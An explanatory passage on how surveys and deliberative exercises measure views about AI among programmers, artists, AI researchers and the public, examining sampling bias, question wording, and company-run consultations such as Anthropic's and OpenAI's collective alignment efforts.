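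Polarization causes a problem that this formula doesn't fix, because critics of AI will tend to invite other critics. If a profession is evenly split, 90% of recruits share their recruiter's view, and all the first participants are critics, then 76% of the third round of recruits will be critics, and the tenth round will still be 55% critics. The pollster should therefore start with people from both camps and record who recruited whom, to see whether either camp recruits from the other. Sharad Goel and Matthew Salganik showed with simulations in 2010 that the margins of error researchers published for such samples were much too narrow, even when every assumption of the method held.

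### Programmers

The best-known survey of programmers uses an open invitation. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, ran the latest one for seven weeks in 2026. The company promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). In its invitation, *the 2026 developer survey is now open for human developers only* (2026), Stack Overflow also urged people to share it as widely as they could.

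Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) received 30,903 responses from 169 countries, but only 14,428 people answered the question about using AI tools at work. Of those, 62% were favourable, 22% unfavourable and 15% neutral. The questionnaire had 103 questions, so many people may have given up before reaching that one, but some may have skipped it because they were tired of the subject.

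The direction of the bias is hard to guess. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 64% now visit the site less for simple questions, which chatbots can answer. Programmers who rely most on AI therefore have less reason to visit and see the invitation, which would make the profession look less favourable than it is. But people who find AI useful may be more willing to answer questions about it. Favourable answers led by 40 points, so favourable views are probably more common than unfavourable ones in the profession, even if the 62% figure is inaccurate.

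The survey's trend in trust is much less reliable because the question changed. A year after Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), which had over 49,000 responses, the survey found that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, up from 31%. In 2025 people rated their trust on a scale from high trust to high distrust. In 2026 they chose between descriptions, and 48% picked "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", which could also describe a programmer who checks everything because she distrusts AI. Only 7% trusted AI with important work decisions. The share with a favourable attitude barely changed, from about 60% in 2025 to 62% in 2026. The sample may also have changed, since the 2026 survey no longer asked whether people were developers by profession.

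JetBrains, which sells programming software, surveyed 24,534 developers for its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025). It weighted the responses by region, employment, programming language and use of JetBrains products, partly to correct for overrepresentation of its own users, but warns that these users may still have been more likely to respond.

### Game developers

Surveys of game developers give very different figures for how many use AI. The Game Developers Conference's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026) found that 36% of the more than 2,300 people it surveyed in the industry used generative AI tools in their jobs. Google Cloud's *90% of Games Developers Already Using AI in Workflows* (2025) put the figure at 90%. A third survey, by the Game Developer Collective and the research firm Omdia, found 29%, according to Outlook Respawn's *AI in video games*.

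| | GDC | Collective and Omdia | Google Cloud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | Published January 2026 | Early 2026 | June–July 2025 |
| Who answered | Over 2,300 industry professionals, 54% of them in the US | Game developers | 615 people working in game development in the US, South Korea, Finland, Norway and Sweden |
| What they used | Generative AI tools, as part of their job | Generative AI tools | AI in their workflows |
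| Share using it | 36% | 29% | 90% |

The gap between the GDC and Google figures may arise partly because "AI" is a broader term than "generative AI" and because the surveys covered different mixes of countries. The definition of a game developer can't explain it. GDC's sample included marketers, investors and executives, who use the tools more than others do, and the figure among people at game studios was only 30%, even further from Google's. Timing doesn't explain the gap either, because Google's survey came first.

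Google also sells AI services to game studios. The Harris Poll had to recruit members of a rare occupation online, so people who falsely claimed that occupation could have inflated the result. But if the true share using AI were 36%, such impostors would have to make up 84% of the sample, even if all of them claimed to use AI, and there is no sign that so many got in.

GDC's figure is probably too low, because some respondents may hide their use of AI. One game designer in California told GDC, "I don't tell anyone how I use AI, for fear of backlash". The Omdia survey's similar result is weaker support than it seems, because Omdia was also GDC's research partner. A studio deciding whether to allow AI tools would learn more from surveying its own staff anonymously than from choosing between 36% and 90%.

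In GDC's 2026 survey, 52% of respondents said generative AI was having a negative impact on the industry, 30% a mixed one and 7% a positive one. The negative share was 18% in 2024 and 30% in 2025. GDC advises against comparing 2026 with earlier years because it redesigned the survey, but it reports this rise anyway. The redesign brought in more business staff, who are more positive about AI, and this should have lowered the negative share. But GDC also revised its questions, and the "mixed" share fell from 51% to 30% in a year, so some of the rise could come from the new wording.

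GDC gives a margin of error of 3 points, which doesn't account for bias in who chose to answer. It acknowledges that North America and Western Europe are over-represented, and 55% of respondents had attended its conference in the past ten years. More than a quarter had been laid off in the past two years. If people with a grievance were more likely to respond, the survey overstates hostility to AI, but only a very large bias could make an even split look like 52% to 7%.

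### Artists and writers

About 16% of GDC's respondents, or roughly 370 people, worked in visual and technical arts, and 64% of them called AI's impact negative. Most of them are employed in one industry, so they can't represent freelance illustrators.

Associations can reach freelancers through their membership lists. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British union for writers, illustrators and translators with about 12,000 members, received around 800 responses to a survey on generative AI. Among respondents, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work to the technology. With so few responses, the result depends heavily on who chose to answer, and people who have lost work have an obvious reason to do so. That could overstate the losses, but the survey could also understate them because many people who left the profession altogether will also have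 left the union.

A University of Cambridge survey of 258 published British novelists in 2025 found that 51% thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, and 39% said their income had already suffered. A third used AI in their writing, mostly for tasks such as looking up information. Britain has no full register of novelists to sample from, and novelists worried about AI had the most reason to respond. Answers about income and AI use describe respondents' own experience, so they are less likely than the forecast to be nonattitudes, but self-selection affects all three figures.

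### AI researchers

AI researchers are easier to list because they put their names on papers. The longest series of surveys of them began in 2016, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains its methods. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts collected the names of people who had published the previous year at six leading venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, or 92%. In all, 2,778 people took part. The response rate was 15%, compared with 21% in 2016 and 17% in 2022.

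The median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question. On one version with a median of 5%, the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures.

Critics suspected that worried researchers were more willing to answer. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents, sending reminders and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It also looked separately at people who had thought little or very little about the effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median was also 5%, so the result didn't come from people with a special interest in the subject.

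That leaves researchers who ignore the email because they find such questions silly. Suppose 50% of those who answered put the risk at 5% or more, but only 40% of those who didn't answer would. The share among all researchers would be 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 40%, or 41.5%. The median would then fall below 5%, but about four in ten researchers would still put the risk of catastrophe at 5% or more. A 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues was 53% larger but had a response rate of 4%, and AI Impacts, which has a rival survey, considers the 2025 survey's methods worse in most respects.

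Self-selection can have a much larger effect when there is no list to sample from. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey to the audience of a talk at Harvard University. Before the talk, their average estimate was 50.5%. The wording and answer options differed slightly from those in the AI Impacts survey, and more than two years had passed since it was run, but people who choose to attend a talk on AI risk are also likely to be worried about it.

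Question wording also affects forecasts. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation could be fully automated. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. Those dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the 69-year gap between them is a reason to be cautious about any single forecast.

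A 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute found an even larger effect. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) reports that people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. When the question asked for a "1 in X" chance and offered examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. A policymaker can reasonably conclude from the AI Impacts surveys that many researchers take the risk seriously, but shouldn't treat 5% as a measured probability in a cost-benefit calculation.

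### Newer surveys of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the same experts repeatedly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents the eighth round of this panel, which repeated a question from the first round in summer 2025. If the same people answer both times, a change in the result means some of them changed their minds. The AI Impacts surveys mostly draw new respondents each time, so a change in their results could also come from differences in who answered.

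Some of the panel's forecasts have been too cautious. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one set of the problems soon after the survey closed. Such errors are a reason to give less weight to experts' policy preferences that depend on AI progressing slowly, though they don't make those preferences less genuine.

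Some newer surveys ask about policy directly. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a November 2026 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. "Slowing or stopping" combines people who want a few more months of testing with people who want a ban, so a legislator would need the two shares separately. She would also need to know whom the organisers invited and how many replied, because a majority among authors at six conferences would mean much more than one among people who answered a call on social media.

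Researchers also disagree among themselves. A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the risks may make people worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read about them. The result is in tension with AI Impacts' finding that researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median answer as everyone else. This may be partly because one survey measured familiarity with the field's concepts, while the other measured how much respondents had thought about the subject.

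### Pew's comparison of experts with the public

The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 American adults in the second half of 2024 and published a comparison of the two groups in 2025. The adults came from Pew's random-sample panel. To find experts, Pew listed authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024 and kept those who lived in the United States.

| | AI experts | US adults |
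| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |
| Worry that government regulation won't go far enough | 56% | 58% |

The experts were far more optimistic than the public but about as supportive of regulation, so citing their optimism as an argument against new rules would misread their views.

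The public may be wrong about some things that experts understand, such as what current models can do, but experts in AI aren't necessarily experts on employment. They also have a stake in the field, since they chose careers in it and many would lose income if it shrank. The sample also leaves out engineers who never speak at conferences.

The experts' views differed widely by gender and employer. Among the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. The overall figure was 56%, so about three quarters of the sample must have been men. With equal numbers of men and women, the same answers would have given about 50%. Six in ten experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. A survey that recruited mainly from company laboratories would therefore have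 found more trust in companies among experts.

### Whose answers to count

Averaging survey answers across a profession gives everyone equal weight, however much each person is affected. Suppose a new image generator raises the annual income of 800 part-time illustrators by $500 each and lowers that of 200 full-time illustrators by $10,000 each. If everyone answers out of self-interest, 80% will approve of it, although the losses total $2 million a year and the gains only $400,000.

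Counting money instead of people gives the most weight to whoever earns the most, and respondents who know that their losses will count have a reason to exaggerate them. It also leaves out everyone outside the profession, such as small publishers who can now afford pictures. Whether a large loss to a few should outweigh small gains to many is a moral question that choosing a formula for the average can't answer.

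She can report the groups separately, so that the decision-maker has to face that question. The useful divisions usually separate winners from losers, such as full-time and part-time workers, employees and freelancers, or managers and staff. In GDC's survey, 19% of executives thought AI was having a positive impact on the industry, compared with 7% of all respondents, and 47% of upper management used AI tools, compared with 29% of the people below them. An AI company that talked only to studio heads would get a misleading idea of how artists would receive its product.

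To report groups separately, a survey needs enough people in each. If full-timers are a fifth of a profession and the budget covers 500 interviews, a proportional sample will include about 100 of them, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Interviewing 250 full-timers and 250 part-timers reduces the margin to about 6 points for each group, and weighting can still produce an overall figure. The pollster should choose the groups before seeing the results, because if there are 20 possible ways to divide the sample, one or two will probably show a striking difference by chance.

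She should also publish the number of people in each group, however small. GDC reported that 57% of the students it surveyed thought AI was having a negative impact, but noted that there were only about 50 of them and called the result a snapshot. Readers can tell from the group's size that the result doesn't establish a majority, because even a random sample that small would have a margin of error of 14 points.

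## Deliberation and other organised public input

A survey records what people think when asked, and many will have considered the question for only a few seconds. Organised deliberation estimates what they would think after reading balanced information and discussing it with people who disagree. The two results can differ without either being wrong. An official who wants to know how voters will react to a new AI rule next month needs a survey, because most voters won't have studied the rule. If she is still drafting the rule and wants to know which trade-offs people would accept once they understood them, deliberation is more useful.

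### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the best-known method, the deliberative poll. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) analysed a large one, "America in One Room", held in Dallas in September 2019. The poll covered immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, but not AI.

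NORC recruited 526 registered voters from its random-sample panel. Before seeing any material, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). They received a briefing, checked by experts with opposing views, that gave the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. Over a long weekend they met in randomly assigned groups of about 13, with moderators trained to hide their own opinions. Each group agreed on questions for panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Before leaving, everyone privately filled in the same questionnaire again.

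Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, who try to agree on recommendations, participants in a deliberative poll give their views in a private questionnaire. They make no group decision and take no show of hands, so they have less reason to go along with the others at their table.

Another 844 voters from the same panel formed a control group. They answered both questionnaires but had no briefing or discussion. Their answers show how much opinion would have moved anyway, for example because of the news, or because people who give an extreme answer once often give a milder one the next time. The estimated effect is

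effect = change among participants − change in the control group.

Democrats who took part rated the Republican Party 13.1 points higher afterwards on a 100-point feeling thermometer, while Democrats in the control group rated it 0.7 points lower, so the estimated effect is 13.8 points. The estimated effect on Republicans' ratings of the Democrats was 14.9 points.

### What happened to the distance between the parties

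Fishkin and his co-authors classed 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarized. Before deliberation, at least 15% of one party had given each of these the highest possible rating, at least 15% of the other had given it the lowest, and most members of each party who took a position were on their party's side. After deliberation, the parties' average ratings were closer on 22 of the 26. The table shows three of the proposals, including one on which the gap grew slightly.

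| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30, 2.39 | 7.05, 4.72 | 3.75, 2.33 |
| A government savings bond for every child | 6.82, 3.51 | 2.68, 1.35 | 4.14, 2.16 |
| A Green New Deal | 8.1, 7.94 | 3.5, 2.96 | 4.59, 4.98 |

Across all 26 proposals, the average gap fell from about 3.9 points to 3.0. That is a large change for one weekend, but three quarters of the gap remained, so "antidote" overstates the effect. The shifts also didn't always favour the same party. Republicans moved a long way towards Democrats on immigration, while Democrats became less supportive of several of their own party's expensive proposals.

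Deliberation had much less effect on the 21 proposals that had not been extremely polarized. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of them. Pew's general question about concern over AI showed a party gap of only 7 points in 2026, so a weekend of discussion may have little partisan difference to reduce. Questions about how much the government should regulate AI would better test whether deliberation narrows party gaps, because some surveys found gaps of 24 points or more on them.

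### Forums on AI run with technology companies

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has used the method for several forums on AI, with Meta as a partner from the start. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on the first forum. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* describes the second. The lab's *People Shaping AI* describes the third, which five other companies joined.

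| Forum | Countries | Participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023, chatbots | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | 1,545, plus 1,108 in a control group |
| October 2024, personalised AI agents | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 |
| November 2025, AI agents | India, US | 503 |

In the 2023 forum, the share of the 393 American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, according to NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*. If a fifth of them changed their answer in either direction, the margin of error on the change would be about 4.4 points, so the 4.6-point rise would barely exceed what chance could explain. Attributing the rise to the forum would also require subtracting any change in the control group.

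Some answers changed more. MediaPost's *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People* reports that the share of Germans who agreed that people will feel less lonely with AI chatbots rose from 31.3% to 38.9%. The increase was 10.6 points in Spain and 0.1 in Brazil. Participants also became less likely to think that chatbots would make students lose their ability to think critically. All these changes favour Meta, which makes chatbots. The participants may have changed their answers because they learned something, but Meta's role is a good reason to read the briefing before relying on the result.

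In 2025, civil society groups and academics, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing. Participants favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to get approval before finalising an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms, which Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports they preferred to having agents infer norms from location or language. A designer could act on that preference, but neither the lab's announcement nor Meta's summary gives percentages, and a 55% majority for an approval step would be a much weaker mandate than a 90% majority.

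### The Program for Public Consultation's policymaking simulation

Flying hundreds of people to one city is too expensive for most decisions. The Program for Public Consultation (PPC), at the University of Maryland, uses an online questionnaire that gives people a briefing and both sides' arguments before asking for a decision. PPC surveyed 1,202 adults about AI this way in July and August 2025, and its report *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces the material they read.

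One proposal would require new AI programs to pass a test before anyone could use them for decisions such as who gets a loan or a job. Respondents read a description, then rated five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternating order. They then saw the proposal again and said whether they favoured it. Between 77% and 84% found each supporting argument convincing, compared with between 59% and 69% for each opposing argument. The most persuasive objection was that federal officials could build their own bias into the tests.

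The first argument for the proposal convinced 83% of people and the first against it convinced 60%, so at least 43% found both convincing. When they had to decide, 79% supported the proposal, including 84% of Republicans, 81% of Democrats and 63% of independents.

The Program for Public Consultation (PPC) reports in *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that it had experts from each side review the text. Still, the description told respondents that the tests would resemble those for new drugs, a comparison that supporters also used and opponents rejected in their first argument. Respondents gave their verdict only once, after the arguments, so nobody knows how many changed their minds. They also had no one to discuss the proposal with. Fishkin and colleagues note that when researchers have tested the parts of a deliberative poll separately, people who received only information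 changed their opinions little or not at all. PPC's method is best understood as a survey of well-informed respondents.

### The 2026 battleground surveys

The Program for Public Consultation (PPC) included AI in its 2026 surveys of politically competitive places. *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports answers from 19,564 adults in 11 states and 28 congressional districts, collected in May and June, and from a national sample of 2,509, collected in February. The last column of the table below gives the lowest and highest support among the 39 places.

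| Proposal | National, 2025 | National, 2026 | Democrats and Republicans, 2026 | Battlegrounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Create a federal AI agency | – | 80% | 85%, 79% | 75–83% |
| Test AI before it makes important decisions | 79% | 78% | 82%, 78% | 71–85% |
| Audit such AI already in use | 78% | 74% | 77%, 73% | 58–77% |
| Label deepfakes | 80% | 86% | 88%, 89% | 82–91% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80% | 82% | 83%, 85% | 77–88% |
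| Seek a treaty on large-scale AI | – | 77% | 82%, 78% | 70–84% |
| Seek a treaty banning autonomous weapons | 74% | 79% | 82%, 81% | 69–84% |

Every proposal had majority support in both parties in every place, and national support never differed by more than 6 points between the parties. Some of the variation between places must be due to chance, because a district sample of 400 includes perhaps 150 members of each party.

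These results are weaker evidence of general bipartisanship than the headline suggests. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reports agreement on 106 policies nationally, but the program chose proposals that earlier surveys had found both parties supported, so widespread agreement was to be expected. The samples also came from opt-in panels, with response rates of 7% to 9%. Bogus respondents may have inflated support in both parties, although they could hardly account for majorities this large.

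PPC says the earlier surveys included briefings and arguments, which suggests that the battleground respondents saw only short descriptions. The 2025 questionnaire took about 20 minutes for AI alone, so full briefings on a dozen other topics would have been impractical. If the 2026 respondents did answer without the arguments, hearing both sides may have changed overall support very little, since national support differed by at most 6 points between the two years. A proper test would give the arguments to a random half of one sample.

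### Anthropic's public constitution

AI companies have also asked the public to help write the rules their models follow. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, gathered about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers turned the public's principles into a "constitution", a list of instructions in plain language, and trained a model to follow it.

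Participants used Polis, an online platform on which people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Polis sorts people into opinion groups according to how they vote, and in this case it found two. To choose principles, the researchers looked for statements that both groups supported. In simplified form,

score = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2.

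Suppose one group has 800 members and the other 200. If 90% of the first group and 20% of the second support a statement, it has 76% support overall but scores only 0.18 (0.9 × 0.2). A statement supported by 70% of each group scores 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7). The second statement ranks higher even though fewer people agree with it, so a large group can't simply outvote a small one.

About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written. The model trained on it showed less social bias on a standard test than a comparison model, and did about as well in mathematics and language. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the comparison model refused to answer. The model was built for research, and Anthropic did not adopt the public's constitution for its products, but in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, about respecting disability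 rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

The exercise involved less deliberation than a deliberative poll. Participants read one another's statements, but they had no balanced briefing, no experts to question and no conversation.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, all of whom could read English. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

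People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of answers, that is well above the 50% expected from random rankings. But the figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that its ranking model had been trained on human preference data, so the model may have interpreted vague rules in ways people like. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

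Researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. The company adopted some, including new wording on political content, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025). It did not adopt those on tailored political content or erotica for adults. It said participants had judged single answers without considering wider risks, such as mass political persuasion. That is a fair objection to the method, since OpenAI could have briefed participants on those risks and asked them again. OpenAI also didn't show participants the final proposals, so it can't be sure it understood their views.

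Both companies dealt with disagreement mainly by looking for views that most participants shared. This is a sensible way to choose a default, but it leaves out the questions that divide people. Users will still raise those questions, so the company alone decides how the model should respond where users disagree most. OpenAI suggests that future work could offer several defaults reflecting different values, and says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment.

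### AI agents that speak for people

Deliberation takes time that most people don't have. Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could attend in someone's place in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Google DeepMind, November 2026). Each agent interviews a real person and then argues for that person's views, unlike a simulated respondent, which doesn't represent a real person.

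The study recruited 746 Americans through Prolific and had them divide a budget among four priorities for AI safety. Everyone tried three processes in random order and rated each out of 10.

| Process | Average satisfaction |
| --- | --- |
| The person joins a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| An agent interviews the person, then joins the discussion instead | 6.9 |
| A single AI interviews the person and writes the policy alone | 6.1 |

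Most participants preferred to take part themselves. The paper reports that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation, but that is the highest result from its three satisfaction measures. Based on its reported effect sizes, the figure is 58% when participants compared the processes directly and 40% for ratings during the discussion. Agents did nearly as well as direct participation on fairness.

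Even the "direct" discussion included only one human, and the other four speakers were agents playing invented people. Participants split evenly when the researchers asked them to compare being represented by an agent with a discussion among humans, which none of them had tried in the study.

A separate experiment used 5,947 discussions among agents for invented people, and randomly varied the instructions each agent received. It measured influence by how close the group's final budget came to the one the person wanted:

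similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences across the four priorities.

If someone wants a 40-30-20-10 split and the group chooses 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, and the similarity is 80. People got a result closer to their own budget if they told their agent to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Speaking later in the round also helped, as did having an agent based on Anthropic's Claude. Telling the agent to rely more on logic than on personal stories made no significant difference.

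Two people with the same opinion could therefore have unequal influence because one of them knew how to write the instructions. If everybody knew how, the advantage would mostly cancel out, but discussions would be longer and less cooperative. Eighty percent of participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation. The paper suggests limiting how often each agent may speak, but nobody has tested whether that would make influence more equal.

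Anthis and colleagues see the greatest promise in using agents for discussions that ordinary people can't join, for example because they involve a company's confidential information. But people who can't see the information can't check whether the agent used it well, so a company would need an independent auditor before calling the result public input.

### Who attends and who writes the briefing

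People who will give up a weekend to discuss policy may differ from those who won't. Organisers reduce this problem by making it easier to attend. For example, NORC once sent someone to milk a participant's cow, according to a Stanford Woods Institute Q&A about a later America in One Room event on climate.

On the first questionnaire, Republicans who took part in Dallas rated their own party 47 points above the Democrats, compared with 51 points in the control group. Democrats who took part favored their own party by 52 points, compared with 49 in the control group. So the participants were not consistently less partisan than the controls. They could still have been more willing to change their minds, which a first questionnaire about policy doesn't measure.

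It is harder to check the briefing for bias. When asked about bias, the climate event's organisers pointed to participants' ratings, and 83% of participants had found the briefing materials valuable. But people who are new to a subject can't notice a good argument that the briefing left out. Republicans were also less satisfied than Democrats with the expert sessions, which 67% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats called valuable. The Dallas event provides stronger evidence against bias, because opinion there moved in different directions on different subjects, which would be unexpected if the briefing had favoured one party throughout.

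For a forum on AI, people on opposing sides could write the briefing together, as the two sides did with the September poll on SB 1047. The organisers could also commission two briefings, each acceptable to both sides, and give each participant one at random. If the two groups ended up with different opinions, the result would depend on which briefing people read, and nobody should present it as the public's informed view.

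### Whether the changes last

Many of the changes fade. Freeman Spogli Institute's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement* describes three further surveys of the Dallas participants in late 2020 and calls the narrowing of party differences short-term. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) includes a question for readers about why people "ultimately went back to their old views". But Fishkin and colleagues report that participants' voting intentions still differed sharply from those of controls more than a year later.

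When opinion changes fade after deliberation, that is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to reduce polarization through discussion. It matters less if the aim is to estimate informed opinion, because a reason can still be good after people forget it. But an official who adopts a rule because 500 informed people supported it will have to defend it to millions who never saw the briefing. She should publish the arguments that changed participants' minds and run an ordinary poll to see how far the wider public is from accepting them.

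### Whether anyone has to act on the result

None of these exercises produced results that were binding on the organisation that would act on them. PPC sends its findings to officials, who can ignore them. OpenAI's staff decided which of the public's proposals to accept, and Anthropic used only one principle from a whole constitution in its products. In *Big Tech driven deliberative projects*, Malkin and Alnemr reviewed projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and examined how each company set its project's purpose and limits. Those limits matter as much as the sample. If participants may discuss how an AI agent should ask for permission, but not whether the company should release it, the results can't show that they oppose its release.

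In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity as a whole and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Independence would let the assembly choose its own questions but leave it unable to enforce its answers, unless companies or governments agreed in advance to be bound by them.

A company can make its consultation more credible without handing over the decision. Before the event, it can name the decision that is still open, promise to publish the results whatever they are, and set a date for answering each recommendation with reasons. Participants would then at least know, before taking part, what their opinions could change. OpenAI did part of this when it released its data and discussed proposals it had rejected.
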